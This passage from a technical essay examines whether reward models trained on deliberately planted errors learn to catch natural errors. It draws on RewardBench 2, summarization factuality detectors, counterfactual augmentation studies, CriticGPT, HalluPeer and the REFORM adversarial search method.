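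For reward models, the most direct comparison comes from how *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) built its Factuality part, which uses real users' questions and answers from nine language models. Some answers came from models given only the question, and others from models also told to make subtle factual errors. GPT-4o sorted the answers into accurate and inaccurate. Each test item combined one accurate answer with three inaccurate ones, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet picked the most accurate of the four. Malik and colleagues discarded the items on which the two judges disagreed, about 30% of the total.

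Malik and colleagues tried three versions, in which the inaccurate answers contained only natural errors, only planted errors, or a mixture. The version with only natural errors was the hardest for reward models. They conclude that reward models are good at detecting errors that a model was told to make. They give no accuracies, so the size of the difference is unknown. They report a correlation above 0.85, but it appears to compare items whose four answers came from one language model with items whose answers came from several. So it doesn't show whether the reward models that are best at catching planted errors are also best at catching natural ones.

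One printed item, on the difference between Test and one-day cricket, suggests what the two kinds of error might look like, though the paper doesn't label which errors were planted. One wrong answer mentions a "bat-smacking bonus" for hitting sixes, an invented rule that was probably planted. In another, each team plays at least four innings in a Test match. Four is the usual maximum for both teams together, so a model could make this mistake without being asked to. A reward model could reject the first answer because the phrase is bizarre, but rejecting the second requires knowledge of the rules.

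The natural items may also be harder because their labels are less reliable. Instructing a model to make errors gives a reason to expect one, but the label on a natural error depends entirely on the judges. A reward model that correctly disagreed with both judges would be marked wrong. On the other hand, a natural error counted only if the judges noticed it, so the hardest natural errors are probably missing.

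This experiment supports only the first premise, because Malik and colleagues changed the errors in the test, not the errors the reward models were trained on.

A degradation pair is supposed to have exactly one error, but natural errors can occur together. *OptArgus* (2026), which tests ways to detect the mistakes language models make when they turn optimization problems into mathematics, notes that one natural output may contain several interacting errors.

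### What Crome's factuality gain leaves open

Crome scores 6.5 points higher than a plain reward model on the Factuality part of RewardBench 2, but the gain could come from either natural or planted errors. The final version of that part has 213 natural items and 269 planted ones, so more than half of it uses the kind of error that Crome trained on. (These counts add up to 482, slightly more than the published total of 475 prompts.)

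Crome ranked about 31 more items correctly than the plain model. If all 31 were planted items, its accuracy on those rose by more than 11 points and its accuracy on natural errors did not change. The published score could also reflect an equal gain on both kinds. Scoring the two groups separately would show the gain on each without any new training.

Results on the other parts of RewardBench 2 give some reason for concern. The wrong answers in the math and precise instruction-following parts are all natural, and Crome did slightly worse than the plain model on both. Its large gains were on parts where at least some of the wrong answers were produced with special prompts. But the losses were small, and the pattern may be unrelated to where the errors came from.

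The best-of-N results on grade-school math are more encouraging. Every wrong solution there contained natural errors, and Crome still did slightly better than the baselines. But it's unclear how much of the gain came from the planted errors, because Crome also trained on upgrades and ties.

### Detectors that learned the wrong errors

Researchers who study automatic summaries faced this problem earlier. A summary can contradict its source article or add things the article doesn't mention, and labeling such errors by hand is expensive. FactCC, a detector from 2020, was therefore trained on correct summaries that a program had corrupted by swapping names, numbers or pronouns, or by adding "not".

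Goyal and Durrett (2021), in *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, tested detectors trained on this kind of data. They also tried a subtler source of errors, the tenth-best output of a paraphrasing model, on the assumption that low-ranked paraphrases are more likely to distort the facts. The detectors were consistently more than 90% accurate on new examples of the same synthetic errors. The table shows the best accuracy on summaries written by real systems, where guessing would score 50%. For each of the two news collections, CNN/Daily Mail and XSum, the synthetic training data came from that collection's own articles.

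| Training data | Real errors, CNN/Daily Mail | Real errors, XSum |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped names, numbers and pronouns | 76.7 | 53.6 |
| Low-ranked paraphrases | 72.1 | 54.2 |
| 2,000 XSum summaries with errors marked by people | 55.9 | 78.7 |

On XSum, the detectors trained on tens of thousands of synthetic examples did little better than guessing. Goyal and Durrett's explanation is that swapping names and pronouns seldom produces the most common kinds of error in real summaries. About 60% of a leading system's errors on XSum were information that the article didn't contain. On CNN/Daily Mail, systems mostly mixed up events while compressing or joining sentences. For example, one summary said two boys were in critical condition in the U.S. Virgin Islands, when they were in a hospital after a trip there.

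In the last row of the table, training on real errors from XSum worked well on XSum but barely beat guessing on CNN/Daily Mail. So natural errors can fail to transfer too, and transfer seems to depend on whether the training errors resemble the errors found in use. A modern language model that tailors each error to the prompt should produce a closer match than a program that swaps names. The results are therefore stronger evidence against training on mismatched errors than against planting errors in general.

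### Why narrow edits teach narrow lessons

Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, found that training a classifier on texts edited to change their labels helped it on new kinds of data, but no more than training on the same number of ordinary examples. The edited examples could also make the classifier less robust on tests designed to be difficult.

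Joshi and He (2021) offer an explanation in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*. Their example comes from the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The first sentence describes a lady standing next to her two children, who are eating a pizza. The second says that the two children near the lady are eating something, which follows from the first. If "eating" is changed to "drinking", it no longer follows. A classifier trained on this pair alone learns that only the verb matters, because every other word appears with both labels. It would then miss an edit that changes "two children" to "three children".

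Joshi and He prove a version of this for a simple linear classifier. If the edits cover every content feature, the classifier learns to ignore style. If they cover only some, it also ignores the unedited content features, because it can't distinguish them from style. When the edited features carry too little of the content signal, the classifier performs worse than one trained without edits.

The same thing happens in the toy reward model used earlier. Suppose that content has two parts, facts with weight a₁ and reasoning with weight a₂, and that style has weight b. In ordinary pairs, the better answer leads by 1 on all three, which fixes only the total, a₁ + a₂ + b = 2.20. An even split would give reasoning a weight of 0.73. Adding degradation pairs that contain only factual errors, with labels that are 90% reliable, sets a₁ to 2.20, which leaves a₂ + b = 0. If tie pairs then set b to 0,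 a₂ is also 0, so training has removed the model's sensitivity to bad reasoning along with its style bias.

Joshi and He also tested this with RoBERTa, a small language model. Each training set had 1,400 examples, half of them edited, with only one type of edit per set. The table shows accuracy on test examples with various types of edit.

| Training data | Tested on replaced words | Tested on inserted words | Tested on negations |
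|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples | 75.2 | 74.9 | 69.3 |
| Replaced words | 79.7 | 68.6 | 66.0 |
| Inserted words | 67.8 | 79.3 | 55.0 |
| Replaced phrases | 77.1 | 76.4 | 66.8 |

Training on replaced or inserted words helped with the same type of edit and hurt on the others. Training on replaced phrases, the broadest type of edit, did much less harm. But on a question-answering dataset, where the edits made up a small part of the training data, training on replaced words raised average accuracy on all five types of edit that Joshi and He tested.

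The edits also strengthened a shortcut, which is the clearest support for the second premise. Negation words such as "not" already tended to mark contradictions in the original data, and the people who wrote the edits reinforced that link by habitually using negation to create contradictions. Classifiers learned this habit from the edits. When Joshi and He tested them on sentences that contain a negation but don't contradict anything, accuracy was 63.3% after training on ordinary examples and 55.7% after training on edited ones.

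Crome is less exposed to this problem than a method with one type of edit, because it lists five attributes for each prompt and keeps all the original pairs. But its attribute lists seldom mention exact instructions such as word limits, so Joshi and He's account would predict its failure to improve on tests of such instructions.

### Two cases in which planted errors taught something general

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a language model trained to review code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT, then described each bug. They were also asked to check that an existing AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. Other critiques of the same code could then be rated partly by whether they found the inserted bug, whose location was known. Most of CriticGPT's training data came from this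 process.

Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases on natural bugs. CriticGPT's critiques were also more comprehensive than ChatGPT's on both natural and planted bugs. The natural bugs were relatively easy, since a person had already caught each of them. Even so, these results are good evidence that training on planted errors can help with natural ones. McAleese and colleagues also found that training on unmodified code produced worse critics, and that people agreed less about which critiques of such code were better. Knowing where an error is makes the training signal more reliable, which may make up for the error being less natural.

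In the same experiment, McAleese and colleagues tested whether planted bugs have a signature by training classifiers to tell altered code from untouched code. Small models did poorly, and larger ones did steadily better. So when people plant bugs carefully, the signature is hard to find, though perhaps not for a large model. The classifiers may also have been detecting the bugs themselves, which would be harmless.

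The second case, *HalluPeer* (2026), trained detectors only on scientific peer reviews into which a language model had inserted false statements. The researchers then checked 1,161 real reviews from a different conference and found 20 genuine errors. The best detector caught all 20 but wrongly flagged 22.1% of the rest. If those rates are per review, that is about 250 false alarms. Flagging reviews at random at that rate would catch only four or five of the errors, so some of what the detector learned from inserted errors carried over to real ones.

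The detectors' performance also stayed about the same when other language models planted the test errors, which suggests that the detectors had not relied on one model's phrasing. But the instructions and the list of error types did not change, so the detectors may still have learned to detect those types in particular.

### Harder faults, more varied faults and repaired answers

Training on planted errors that are harder to detect should help a reward model catch the natural errors it currently misses. McAleese and colleagues reported that asking contractors to get bugs past a critic made the bugs noticeably subtler. Crome's confidence filter also favors harder errors, by dropping pairs that a baseline reward model already ranks correctly. But the filter can only choose among the errors that the rewriting model planted. Crome also instructs that model to do significant damage and rejects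 rewrites that are only slightly worse, which must exclude many of the subtle, plausible errors that models make unprompted.

More varied edits also help. Joshi and He kept the number of training examples fixed while adding one type of edit at a time, and accuracy on a different dataset rose. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) reports similar benefits from rewrites of movie reviews that change more of the text than a minimal edit. On most tests from other sources, training on these rewrites worked better than training on human-written edits. Human-written edits still gave the best results on human-edited tests, as one would expect if classifiers partly learn how a dataset was made.

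However, looser rewrites do not suit degradation pairs, because they also change the style. A developer could instead add variety by using several rewriting models and more error types, while keeping each edit small.

Upgrade pairs bring natural errors into training, because the rejected answers they improve contain whatever mistakes their authors made. The missing "Table 1" in the global-warming example was a natural error. But most of the upgrades in that example added explanation instead of correcting anything, and it is unknown how many of Crome's upgrades fix a false statement. Training one reward model on upgrades alone and another on degradations alone, then testing both on natural errors, would show whether reward models learn more from repaired mistakes than from planted ones.

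### Searching for a reward model's own failures

A rewriting model has no information about which errors a particular reward model misses. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) describes REFORM, a method that uses the reward model itself to find those errors. REFORM searches for good answers that the reward model scores too low and bad answers that it scores too high.

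To find an underrated good answer, REFORM starts with a language model that already follows the preferences in the data, so that whatever it writes should be acceptable. At each step, the method takes the k likeliest next tokens and chooses the token t that gives the lowest value of

r(x, answer so far + t) − α log π(t)

Here r is the reward model's score and π(t) is the probability that the language model gives to the token. The first term steers the answer toward a low score, and the second keeps the text fluent. The preprint has a plus sign before α, which would favor unlikely tokens and must be a mistake. REFORM searches for an overrated bad answer by steering a language model trained on reversed preferences toward a high score.

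The search covers only the 5% of training pairs on which the reward model has the lowest loss, because earlier work suggests that these influence it most. REFORM keeps a new good answer only if it scores below the original bad one, and a new bad answer only if it scores above the original good one. It adds these answers to the training set with the correct labels, which makes the set about 10% larger, then trains a new reward model from scratch.

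Pathmanathan and Huang tested REFORM on two safety preference datasets. They had a language model make preferred answers wordier, capitalize or misspell harmful words, or repeat harmful phrases, and measured how much the reward model's accuracy fell. They report that REFORM improved robustness by 35 to 45% on average, although it did slightly worse on capitalization. On the 512 unaltered test pairs in each dataset, accuracy fell from 63.3% to 62.7% (three pairs) in one and from 68.8% to 67.0% (nine pairs) in the other.

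REFORM finds errors that the reward model makes, but the text that exposes them is far from natural. One of the answers that the reward model scored too low is a refusal to help with a "CybeaR AttaCK", full of stray capitals and misspellings. Training on it teaches the reward model that a misspelled refusal is still better than harmful instructions, which is closer to invariance training than to practice at catching mistakes. The labels also depend on the assumption that steering the language model didn't change whether its answers were good or bad, and the experiments don't cover factual errors.

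A developer could apply the same principle to ordinary answers by sampling many of them, finding the wrong ones that the reward model scores highest, and adding those to the training data. This would provide natural errors that are hard for the reward model to detect. The developer would need a reliable way to tell that an answer is wrong, which exists for code with tests, math problems with known solutions, and instructions that a program can check. Planted errors are most useful for tasks without such a check.

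### Errors that the rewriting model does not recognize

A language model can plant a factual error on purpose only if it has the fact right. If it has the fact wrong, its "degraded" answer may be more accurate than the original. In the global-warming example, the clarity rewrite similarly deleted a false claim, so the label favored the answer that kept it.

The checking step has the same limit, particularly when one model both writes and checks. Malik and colleagues discarded 30% of items, which suggests how often two strong models can disagree about accuracy, although their tasks differed, with GPT-4o sorting single answers and Claude choosing among four. A second model from another developer would catch some bad labels, but not those caused by a misconception both models share.

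Still, planting an error is easier than finding one. A language model can flip a sign in a correct derivation and know where the error is, even if it would have overlooked the same flipped sign in someone else's work. A reward model trained on many pairs of original and altered answers could therefore become better at finding errors than the model that planted them, which may partly explain why Crome ranked answers more accurately than Gemini did as a judge.

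The rewriting model can't deliberately plant an error that it would judge correct. Such errors matter a lot in practice, because the language model that developers are training has probably learned from much the same text and may make the same mistakes. The rewriting model would then judge those false answers correct, and best-of-N selection or reinforcement learning could favor them. A stronger rewriting model would recognize more of these errors, but correct labels for the rest need another source, such as a program that runs the code, a trusted reference or a human expert.
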